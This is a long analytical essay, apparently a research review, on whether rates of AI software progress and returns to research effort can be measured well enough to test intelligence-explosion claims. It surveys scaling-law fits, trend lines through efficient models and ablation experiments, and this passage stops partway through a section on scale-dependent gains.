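# Can AI research progress be measured well enough to support claims of an intelligence explosion?

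## What an intelligence explosion claim says, and what would have to be measured

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, and AI progress becomes very fast as a result. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design machines better than itself. Its successors could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

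Stated this way, the argument contains no quantities. The improvements might arrive over weeks or decades, and building a better machine might require things besides a design, such as a factory.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a more exact modern version of the claim. It supposes that AI systems become able to do everything an AI company's research staff do at a computer, from proposing ideas to interpreting experiments, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the new system could run a great many copies. Eth and Davidson put the number at probably hundreds of thousands for a leading model of early 2025, and at many millions within a few years. The copies look for better software, which lets the same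 chips run more copies or cleverer ones, which then look for further improvements.

Eth and Davidson assume a fixed chip stock, although they do not expect one, because sceptics often object that chips take years to design and build. A loop that runs on software alone would avoid that delay. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two slower loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them. A software improvement takes about three months to have an effect, because a new model must be trained. A new chip design takes many months, because factories must adopt it and produce a stock of chips, and a new factory takes years. The software loop is therefore the one that could accelerate suddenly, and most of the argument over measurement concerns it.

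AI companies now set target dates for the first step. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI considered its goal of an "automated research intern" met and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also said that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures how much AI labour goes into research, but not how much sooner the next model arrives.

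### Three claims of rising strength

The term "intelligence explosion" can refer to any of three claims, and evidence for a weaker claim does little to support a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that AI tools help researchers produce new AI models sooner than they would without them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a closed workshop in July 2025 that included researchers from the leading companies. Participants confirmed that the companies already used their best models to help build better ones, but they reached no consensus on whether progress would then accelerate or level off.

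Researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply a researcher's output, is different from the rate of AI progress. A team that writes code twice as fast may still wait for the same chips to finish the same experiments. Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold at AI compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers pointed out that the wording was unclear, Anthropic explained in April 2026 that it could mean either doubled progress in capabilities or doubled researcher productivity, and that the company meant the first.

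A stronger claim is that several years of progress will happen in one. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the essay *Situational Awareness*, describes a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement includes achieving a "generational" improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. The critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defined a generational improvement or gave a way to equate one release with another. The objection is fair because a company chooses which of its releases get a new number. The critique proposes using the time horizon instead, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Under its proposal, a company would halt once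 the horizon at 50 percent success passes two months.

The strongest claim is that the speed-up sustains itself. Davidson and colleagues define acceleration as each increment of capability arriving more quickly than the last. Suppose new models, each a comparable improvement on the last, arrive every twelve months, and then every four months once AI does the research. Three years of progress would then fit into one, but progress would stop accelerating if the interval stayed at four months. The strongest claim requires the interval to keep shrinking. Davidson and colleagues would still call a one-time jump in speed an intelligence explosion if it were large enough, but they decline to specify how fast progress must be for the term to apply.

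### A unit for progress

"A year of progress" needs a unit, and the usual one is computation. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first, general stage on large amounts of data; post-training covers the later stages that shape behaviour and reasoning. More training compute tends to give a better model in a fairly regular way, which researchers describe with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, size and data. In its simplest form the law is

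L = E + A / C^α

where L is the model's error at predicting text, C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are numbers fitted to experiments.

Software progress means reaching the same capability with less training compute, through better algorithms, data or training methods. Many authors call it algorithmic progress. The research group Epoch AI thinks that name is probably a misnomer, because much of the improvement may come from better data. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which developers could cut training compute and still get the same performance. A gain of g has the same effect in the formula as multiplying C by g, and the product g × C is called effective compute.

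Suppose a laboratory's old method needs 12 units of training compute to reach some score, and its new method needs 4. The compute-equivalent gain is 3. The laboratory then buys more chips and trains with the new method on 36 units. Its effective compute is 108 units, measured in terms of the old method, which is nine times the original 12. A factor of three comes from the added compute and a factor of three from software.

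Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the same factors to explain what doubling the rate of progress means. If effective compute grows ninefold in an ordinary year, a year at double speed brings two ordinary years' growth, which is about 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling the inputs to research would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The arithmetic assumes that the gain is 3 at every size of training run. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute. This happens because the new method changes the exponent α, and so the slope of the curve. The new method in the example might be worth a factor of 3 on a small run and 5 on a large one. Buying more chips would then raise the measured software gain even if nobody had discovered anything new. The measured gain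 also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method used for comparison.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is another case that fits the definition poorly. Epoch AI notes that the small model appears to need very little compute for its ability, partly because the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Distillation also gives no access to abilities beyond those of the larger model.

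### Why 1 is the threshold

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Economists represent this with one number, r, the returns to research effort. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2 to the power r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

Forethought uses a toy model to illustrate the effect of this number. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer because the work required grows faster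 than the workforce, so progress slows.

Now suppose each doubling is only one and a half times as hard as the last. The second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the third takes a little over a month. If this continued without limit, the model would reach infinite efficiency eight months after the start, but physical limits would prevent that.

The dividing line is r = 1, where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before. Twice the workforce does twice the work in the same time, so growth stays exponential. In general, each doubling lasts 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is longer if r is below 1 and shorter if r is above 1.

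Software could still improve quickly with r below 1. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, each later doubling would take 35 percent longer than the one before, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare that with a year of current progress in software and hardware combined.

The toy model leaves out a good deal, including the chips that real researchers need for experiments. How much this omission matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one research input, such as labour, can replace another, such as computing power. The loop also depends on how much computing power a finished model needs to run, while most of the data concern how much developers need to train one. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

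### An attempt at a question with an answer

In a 2025 pilot, the Forecasting Research Institute and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to turn "progress triples in speed" into a question that forecasters could assign a probability to (METR, 2025). Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This threshold is demanding because growth compounds. If the baseline were Anthropic's illustrative ninefold a year, effective compute would have to grow about 530,000-fold in two years, or an average of 729-fold a year.

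The organisers then defined the growth between an early model and a later one as how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the later model using algorithms from the earlier model's time, given about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. To decide what counts as a match, a panel of experts would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. Earlier work had often compared models by their error at predicting text, but that measure misses what post-training adds, including the training behind models that reason before they answer.

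The panel was hypothetical, and no one has to convene it. No one is likely to train a 2018 method at modern scale to see how it performs either, because that would be very expensive. The question therefore has an answer in principle, but anyone resolving it would have to estimate it.

The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting platform. The experts gave a median probability of 20 percent and the superforecasters 8 percent. The medians were closer, at 20.5 and 18 percent, on the assumption that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks about a day long, would have changed both groups' forecasts little, since many participants already expected it by 2027.

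METR saw signs that participants had not all answered the same question. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on whether it did. METR's summary also describes the threshold in two ways. The formal question compares progress with the average pace of 2018 to 2024, while the introduction describes the event as repeating, every year, the progress of the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. These thresholds are the same only if the pace was the same in both periods. The formal question also counts chips as well as software and does not specify a cause, so a large enough surge in spending could make the answer yes without any automated research, though both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical compute unlikely. Anthropic's threshold is stricter because it requires that the doubling be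 plausibly due in large part to automation, as opposed to more staff or more compute.

The medians are fragile because they come from only 18 people, some of whom differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The medians may also have been low. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a larger survey by the Forecasting Research Institute from the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14 percent on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. But the survey does not show that these forecasters also underestimate acceleration, which would be a different mistake from underestimating a benchmark score.

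### The measurements the claim needs

Anyone testing the claim has to do the hard parts that the pilot's organisers could leave to an imaginary panel. The first is to measure the rate of software progress, meaning how much less training compute a given capability takes each year. That requires a measure of capability that stays useful for longer than a single benchmark, which models soon master. One candidate is a capability index, a single score fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that recent training has improved models most at tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as code and mathematics, and that progress there need not extend to the other abilities research requires. A rise in an index built from such tasks therefore need not mean that those other abilities have improved.

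The measured rate of software progress also has to exclude the effect of growth in compute. If many software gains depend on scale, fast progress in the past came partly from buying more chips, and the historical rate would overstate what a laboratory could achieve with a fixed stock of chips, which is the situation the modern argument assumes.

When a laboratory reports that a change cut its training costs by a fifth, someone has to check the result by comparing models trained with and without the change, preferably at more than one size. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

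It is hard to combine the results of separate experiments into a total gain. Ten improvements that each help by a factor of 1.1 multiply to about 2.6 if they are independent. If several of them fix the same weakness, the total is smaller, and testing each one separately does not show how much smaller.

The remaining thing to measure is how research effort translates into progress. Without this, nobody can estimate r or distinguish the effect of automation from the effect of larger budgets. Effort is hard to measure once machines do part of the work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that the existing data are mostly benchmark scores, which may not reflect how much research AI automates. They want companies to track how researchers spend their time, how laboratories divide their compute between uses, and what share of research spending goes to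 capital instead of labour. Toner and colleagues are less hopeful that such data would resolve the disagreement, because people who disagree about an explosion also start from different assumptions about how AI research works, and can reconcile the same data with their own view.

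## Efficiency trends across published language models

Outsiders can attempt one of these measurements, the rate of software progress, without a laboratory's cooperation. Since the early 2010s, researchers have published language models along with their sizes, training data and test results, which is enough for a rough estimate. Such studies are observational, and most of their difficulties arise because researchers are mostly comparing models that other people built for other purposes.

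Nearly all the estimates come from two methods. One draws a line through the models that reach a fixed score with the least compute. The other fits a scaling law that includes the date.

### Lines through the cheapest models

To estimate the efficiency trend, a researcher picks a score on some test and lists the models that reach it, with the release date and training compute of each. The researcher keeps only the models that used less compute than every earlier model on the list, plots their compute by date on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. If the lowest training compute falls from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 FLOP in two years, the line drops by a factor of ten a year, and that factor is the estimated yearly gain from software.

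*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) made an early measurement of this kind for image recognition. It tracked how much compute was needed to train a network to match the score of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of test images. By 2019, EfficientNet could match that score with 1/44 of the training compute. The compute needed had therefore halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

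Hernandez and Brown retrained most of the networks from public code instead of relying on reported figures. Small decisions still affected the result. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how large a correction a network makes at each training step, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

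The choice of target score can matter more than any of this. In Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu showed that the estimated pace of software progress could vary by around a factor of ten depending on the target. An old method can reach an easy target with a modest amount of extra compute, which makes software look unimportant. With a hard target, the old method might need an astronomical amount of compute, so nearly all the progress is attributed to software.

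### A scaling law with a date in it

In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu avoided the problem of choosing a target by fitting a scaling law to many image models at once, with a term for the passage of time. This gives a single rate of progress that in effect averages over easy and hard targets. They found that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition halved about every nine months, nearly twice as fast as Hernandez and Brown's figure. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that the method needs a lot of data, which is seldom available at high quality, and that the assumed scaling law is unlikely to be exactly right.

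In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models, and most later work starts from their estimate. They gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, two of them from Wikipedia. About 231 models had everything the method needs: an error at predicting text, a publication date, a number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and an amount of training data. The results covered 2012 to 2023 and came from around 200 papers and the team's own evaluations of 25 models.

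The starting point is a scaling law with separate terms for model size and data:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is again the level that the error cannot go below. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so this law is a more detailed version of the earlier one, which uses compute alone.

Ho and colleagues then assumed that better software has the same effect as a larger model and more data. They replaced N and D in the formula with

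N × e^(p(Y − Y₀)) and D × e^(q(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and p and q are the yearly growth rates in how efficiently models use parameters and data. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the observed errors. Since compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate p + q, and the compute needed for a fixed error halves every ln 2 / (p + q) years. A combined rate of 1.04, for example, gives a halving time of eight months and a yearly gain of about 2.8-fold.

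The headline result is eight months. The team tested how well about 90 versions of the formula predicted models left out of the fit, and the preferred version did well, with an R² of about 0.91.

The uncertainty around the eight-month estimate widened between versions of the paper. The first version gave a range of about 5 to 14 months, or 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference gave about 2 to 22 months, or 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the earlier one is a 95 percent interval from the preferred formula alone, while the later one is a 90 percent interval that pools many versions of the formula and so includes uncertainty about which is right. The pooling widened the range by more than the lower confidence level narrowed it.

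The preferred formula's estimate also changed between versions of the paper, which the headline figure does not show. Its halving time fell from 8.4 months in the first version to 6.1 months in the conference version, raising the yearly gain from 2.7-fold to 3.9-fold. As a check, the team drew lines through the models that reached each of two performance levels with the least compute. This gave halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, or yearly gains of about 2.0-fold and 1.7-fold. Both results lie inside the pooled interval but imply considerably slower progress than the headline figure.

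Ho and colleagues also divided the credit for better performance between software and scale. They used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages how much each factor adds over the different orders in which one could add it. On this accounting, 60 to 95 percent of the gains came from greater compute, in the form of larger models and more data, and 5 to 40 percent came from software. The two ends of the range come from different pairs of models, so it is not a margin of error. Software's share was about 40 percent between a network of 2012 and a better design of 2016, but only about 5 percent between an early transformer of 2018 and OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. (The transformer is the design behind nearly all current language models.)

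This split counts against the argument that software alone could produce an explosion, because most of the past improvement came from growth in physical compute, which the argument holds fixed. But software's smaller contribution could still be large. If the halving time held from 2014 to 2023, software progress over those years was equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and the team did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in its data.

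Ho and colleagues also tested for acceleration by letting the rate of software progress change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. The rates before and after the change differed markedly only when they chose 2017, and they concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. They warned that the test could miss a smaller speed-up and that the method cannot give reliable rates over short periods. The rate of software progress could therefore double some time before a fit like this one showed it.

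### What tenfold compute buys

Laboratories adopt better methods and start larger training runs at the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate. Suppose one model comes out a year after another, uses ten times the compute and scores 10 points higher on a test. If tenfold compute alone adds 6 points, better methods account for the other 4. Gaining those 4 points through compute alone would take 10^(4/6), or about 4.6, times as much compute. If tenfold compute adds 9 points, better methods account for only 1 point, which would take 10^(1/9), or about 1.3, times as much compute.

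Both cases produce the same two scores, so the scores cannot be used to tell which case is true. Adding hundreds more models helps little if the newer ones are also larger. The useful models are unusually large or small for their date, and there are few of them.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to find out separately how much compute buys. They measured capability with an index fitted to 38 benchmarks and described it with the formula

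capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the amount of capability that extra compute buys and b stands for the quality of the software. To estimate k they used families of models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same data and methods. Inside such a family the software is constant, so any difference in capability should come from compute. Three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Given that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. The estimate is therefore a sixfold gain a year.

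The value of k comes from twelve models made by a single company, and it differs between the three model families. The estimated efficiency gain is fourfold a year using the k from Llama 2, fivefold using Llama and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. The team could not explain why extra compute had helped the Llama 3.1 models so little. With statistical error included, the estimates range from no gain to 50-fold.

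Other choices changed the estimate about as much. When the team estimated k from all the models with known compute, the yearly gain fell to 2.7-fold. They regard that as too low because newer models are both larger and better made, so the slope for compute includes some of the effect of better software. A plain regression on compute and date together gave 20-fold. Drawing lines through the models that used the least compute gave a median of 10-fold, with individual lines ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold. The team's central estimates therefore ranged from 2.7-fold to 20-fold, even with the same capability index.

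Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon and compared models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 family and in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute, at a similar slope in both families. In their framework, the growth rate of the time horizon equals this slope multiplied by the sum of the growth rates of compute and software. Since the time horizon and compute are both observable, Whitfill et al. could use the slope to calculate the software growth rate, which they put at about 3.5-fold a year.

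Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecasts that research depends on computing power for experiments and is not constrained by labour. They state that this assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so their forecasts are not evidence against one.

### Laboratories differ

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, criticizes another assumption in the 2024 fit. The formula makes software quality depend only on the date, which implies that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. This is plainly false, but it would not bias the estimate if differences in methods were unrelated to the size of training runs. However, laboratories choose the size of a run after seeing how good their methods are.

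If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, their models have low errors for both reasons, but the fit attributes both effects to data. It therefore overestimates the effect of data and underestimates software progress. The opposite error is also possible. A laboratory with better methods may be able to lead the market with a modest training run, while a weaker competitor compensates with scale. Data then appears less effective than it is, and the estimate of software progress is too high.

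Whitfill simulated this using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, and set the true rate of progress at 45 percent a year. The fitted rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between quality and data was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

The 2024 fit may be biased toward overstating progress in data efficiency. The rate of that progress, q, is the fitted effect of time divided by β, the exponent on data. Experiments that hold the method constant give a β of around 0.37, while the 2024 fit gives around 0.04. If the experimental value is right and everything else stays the same, the fit overstates progress about ninefold.

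The factor of nine divides the growth rate, not the yearly multiple. If it applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would rise from eight months to six years, and the yearly gain would fall from 2.8-fold to about 12 percent. At that pace, it would be hard to call software a major source of progress.

But the ninefold figure is a rough first pass, as Whitfill says. The experiments and the 2024 fit could disagree for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. The correction also assumes that better laboratories use less data than their rivals. If better laboratories tend to train larger models, which seems at least as plausible, the published estimate is too low. Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025 studies, nonetheless called the objection potentially devastating in a 2026 Epoch AI newsletter.

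The method of Ho, Denain and colleagues avoids part of the problem because all the models in a family come from one laboratory, but it is limited by how few families are available.

### Catching up with Grok

Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method, fitting trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025. It measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and takes compute figures from Epoch AI's database. Each line tracks the compute needed to reach a given score, with scores spaced five points apart. On the median line, that compute fell 16-fold a year. An average using weights Scher chose by judgement gives a 57-fold annual fall, which the title rounds to 60.

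Scher says these lines measure catch-up, meaning how quickly later developers reproduce an existing ability with less compute. Unlike developers at the frontier, later developers know that the ability is possible, may have read how others achieved it, and can train on the outputs of the stronger model. The lines do not measure how much further the best models would improve if compute stayed constant and research effort surged, which is the frontier progress that an intelligence explosion depends on.

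Some of the individual lines show absurd rates, such as an apparent 30,000-fold annual fall in the compute needed to score 45 points on the index. That line starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored in the same range with far less compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The gap arose because xAI had used more compute than it needed to, not because anyone made a tenfold discovery that week, so the method shows a difference between two companies as a trend over time.

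Ho, Denain and colleagues describe an even stranger case. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a reduction of about 240 million times (5^12) in a year.

Removing one outlier, the 45-point line, would lower Scher's weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. When a commenter suggested that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were responsible for the results, Scher removed both models and recalculated. The average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the method unreliable, because choices that shouldn't matter had such large effects. I see no good reason to prefer the 60 in the title to the median.

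Companies seldom disclose training compute, so many of the most important models are missing from the data or included only with outsiders' guesses. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level first, and perhaps with less compute, but there is no good public estimate of the compute used to train it. If it had been included, the 45-point line might have started lower and fallen less steeply. The method also picks out the model with the least compute, so an estimate that is far too low can determine the whole line, while one that is too high usually has no effect. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave an efficiency gain of about 200-fold a year because the database had wrong entries for a couple of models.

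The compute figures also generally exclude post-training, which Scher thinks used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most models in the data, though not for Grok 4. They also omit the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer a question, so they understate how much compute those models need. Taking these limitations into account, Scher's overall estimate of catch-up was 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

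The table converts the estimates to yearly gains. The ranges are of different kinds and are not directly comparable.

| Source | Models | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Images, 2012–2019 | Retraining to a fixed score | 1.7× | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Images | Scaling law with date | 2.5× | Not converted |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with date | 2.8× | 1.5× to 64× (90% interval) |
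| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language, from 2023 | Slope within model families | 6× | 1× to 50× (across families) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language, from 2023 | Lines through cheapest models | 10× | 2× to 400× (across lines) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language, from 2023 | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× (95% interval) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Language, two families | Slope of time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 40× (95% interval, as Epoch AI lists it) |
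| Scher | Language, 2023–2025 | Lines through cheapest models | 16× median, 57× weighted average | 2× to 30,000× (across lines) |

### Does "several times a year" survive?

Anson Ho reviewed this literature in the Epoch AI newsletter and called the evidence shoddy, but still thought software progress was probably "several times per year". Ho's best guess was 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This estimate covers all training compute, including post-training, and Ho admitted it might be different on another day.

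The main argument for the guess is that different approaches all point to fast progress, which Ho doubts is a coincidence. Ho also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3. The two models used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Based on how much extra compute improved earlier GPT models' scores on that test, the difference amounts to an efficiency gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

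The agreement among these estimates is stronger evidence the more independent they are. They use different measures of capability (error at predicting text, two benchmark indices and the time horizon) and cover different years, so a flaw in one benchmark could not have produced all of them.

The studies overlap considerably in other respects. Anson Ho led two of them and wrote the review that compares them. Scher and the 2025 Rosetta Stone study both take compute figures from Epoch AI, so an error there could distort both. The Rosetta Stone study and Whitfill and colleagues both use a slope from the Llama 3.1 family, but it pointed to 20-fold a year in one study and contributed to an estimate of 3.5-fold in the other. The estimates evidently depend a great deal on how each study measures capability.

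Similar numbers can also describe different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months from three sources. The first is the 2024 estimate for pre-training, the second is a guess of about fourfold improvement a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third comes from the falling prices of using models. These figures support each other less than three similar measurements of the same quantity would.

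The more serious overlap is in the assumptions. The main estimates largely leave out scale-dependent improvements, and they all use data from years in which compute and research staff grew while software improved. Such data cannot show how much software would have improved on a fixed stock of chips.

The methods have different main sources of error. Fitted scaling laws can attribute too much or too little of the improvement to compute. Line drawing doesn't require that attribution, but an inefficient first model or a bad compute estimate can ruin the result. Both methods and the gpt-oss-20b comparison give gains well above the 12 percent a year that the full ninefold correction would imply. These results make very slow progress in reproducing known abilities unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about progress at the frontier.

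An estimate of "several times a year" is also too imprecise for this purpose. A 10-fold annual gain has an exponential growth rate about 2.1 times that of a 3-fold gain. For a given growth in research effort, the estimated returns to that effort, r, rise in the same proportion, so an r of 0.7 would become about 1.5, above the threshold of 1.

More published models would help only a little, because laboratories will still choose the size of their training runs with their methods in mind. Whitfill suggests looking for something that changed laboratories' compute without changing the quality of their methods, or running experiments in which researchers set the compute and the method themselves.

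## Controlled experiments on what made training more efficient

Researchers who train their own models can set the method and the amount of compute separately, which removes the selection problem in the published data. They can also change one part of a training recipe and keep everything else the same. But academic groups can usually afford only small models, so the value of these experiments depends on whether results from small models hold for large ones.

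### Removing one improvement at a time

In an ablation, a researcher replaces one component of a modern training recipe with its older version, retrains the model and measures how many times as much compute it needs to reach the same error. That factor is the newer component's compute-equivalent gain.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for well-known innovations from 2012 to 2023, the years for which Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain. They used a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and tried at least three learning rates for each version. The learning rate is a hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training) that controls how large a correction the model makes at each training step. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach an error of 5.3, the lowest that all versions could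 reach.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising (rescaling) the signals before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the non-linear function inside each layer | 1.17× |
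| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm as the normalisation method | 1.09× |
| Newer schedules for lowering the learning rate during training | under 1.05× |

None of these changes doubled efficiency. Some matter mostly because they make training less likely to fail, a benefit that compute savings don't measure.

Multiplying the gains measured separately for each change overstates their combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design, by reverting the normalisation, position encoding, non-linear function and learning-rate schedule together. The separate gains for these four changes multiply to 3.55, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one. When the team also included the switch to the Transformer from its predecessor, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. The product is too high by a factor of about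 2.7 in both comparisons, so the discrepancy seems to come from the four later changes.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The measured figures come from lines fitted to many training runs. Using individual training curves instead gives a gain of 2.7 from the four changes, much closer to the predicted 3.55, but lowers the gain over the older design to 5.9. Both methods still give less than the product.

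Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. An engineer who tested every old part this way would overestimate what each new part contributed.

If two improvements fix the same weakness, removing either one in an ablation would have little effect because the other would still be there, and the product would be too small. A product that is too large suggests that the parts of a modern Transformer depend on one another.

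*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) instead added improvements to a plain baseline, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2. It tested layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way to run part of the Transformer's calculation on a chip. In a model of about 50 million parameters, the gains from each improvement alone multiply to 3.65, and the model with all three had a gain of 3.48. In a model of about 110 million parameters, the figures are 1.92 and 1.80. The gains in this study therefore very nearly multiply. Whether they do evidently depends on which improvements a team picks and whether it adds or removes them, so a reliable total requires training models with the complete old recipe and the complete new one.

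### Gains that grow with the training run

Even the complete comparison showed an efficiency gain of only 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied this by rough figures from other studies for changes they had not tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each piece of text; 3 for better datasets; and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces. The result is a gain of about 76 times, about 1/290 of the estimate from published models.

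They explain the gap by proposing that the largest gains depend on scale and look modest in small training runs. A scaling experiment can test this by repeating the comparison at several sizes. Plotted on logarithmic scales, a model's error above its floor falls along a roughly straight line as compute grows. The better method saves the same factor of compute at every size if the two methods' lines are parallel, and a growing factor if its line is steeper.

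The older design in their comparison is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a leading approach to language modelling before the Transformer. An LSTM processes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and carries information forward in a memory of fixed size. A Transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones, and during training a chip can process all the tokens of a passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a dozen or more sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for the Transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM, and fitted the scaling law

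L = 1.9 + A / C^α

to the best result at each amount of compute C. The exponent α came out at 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

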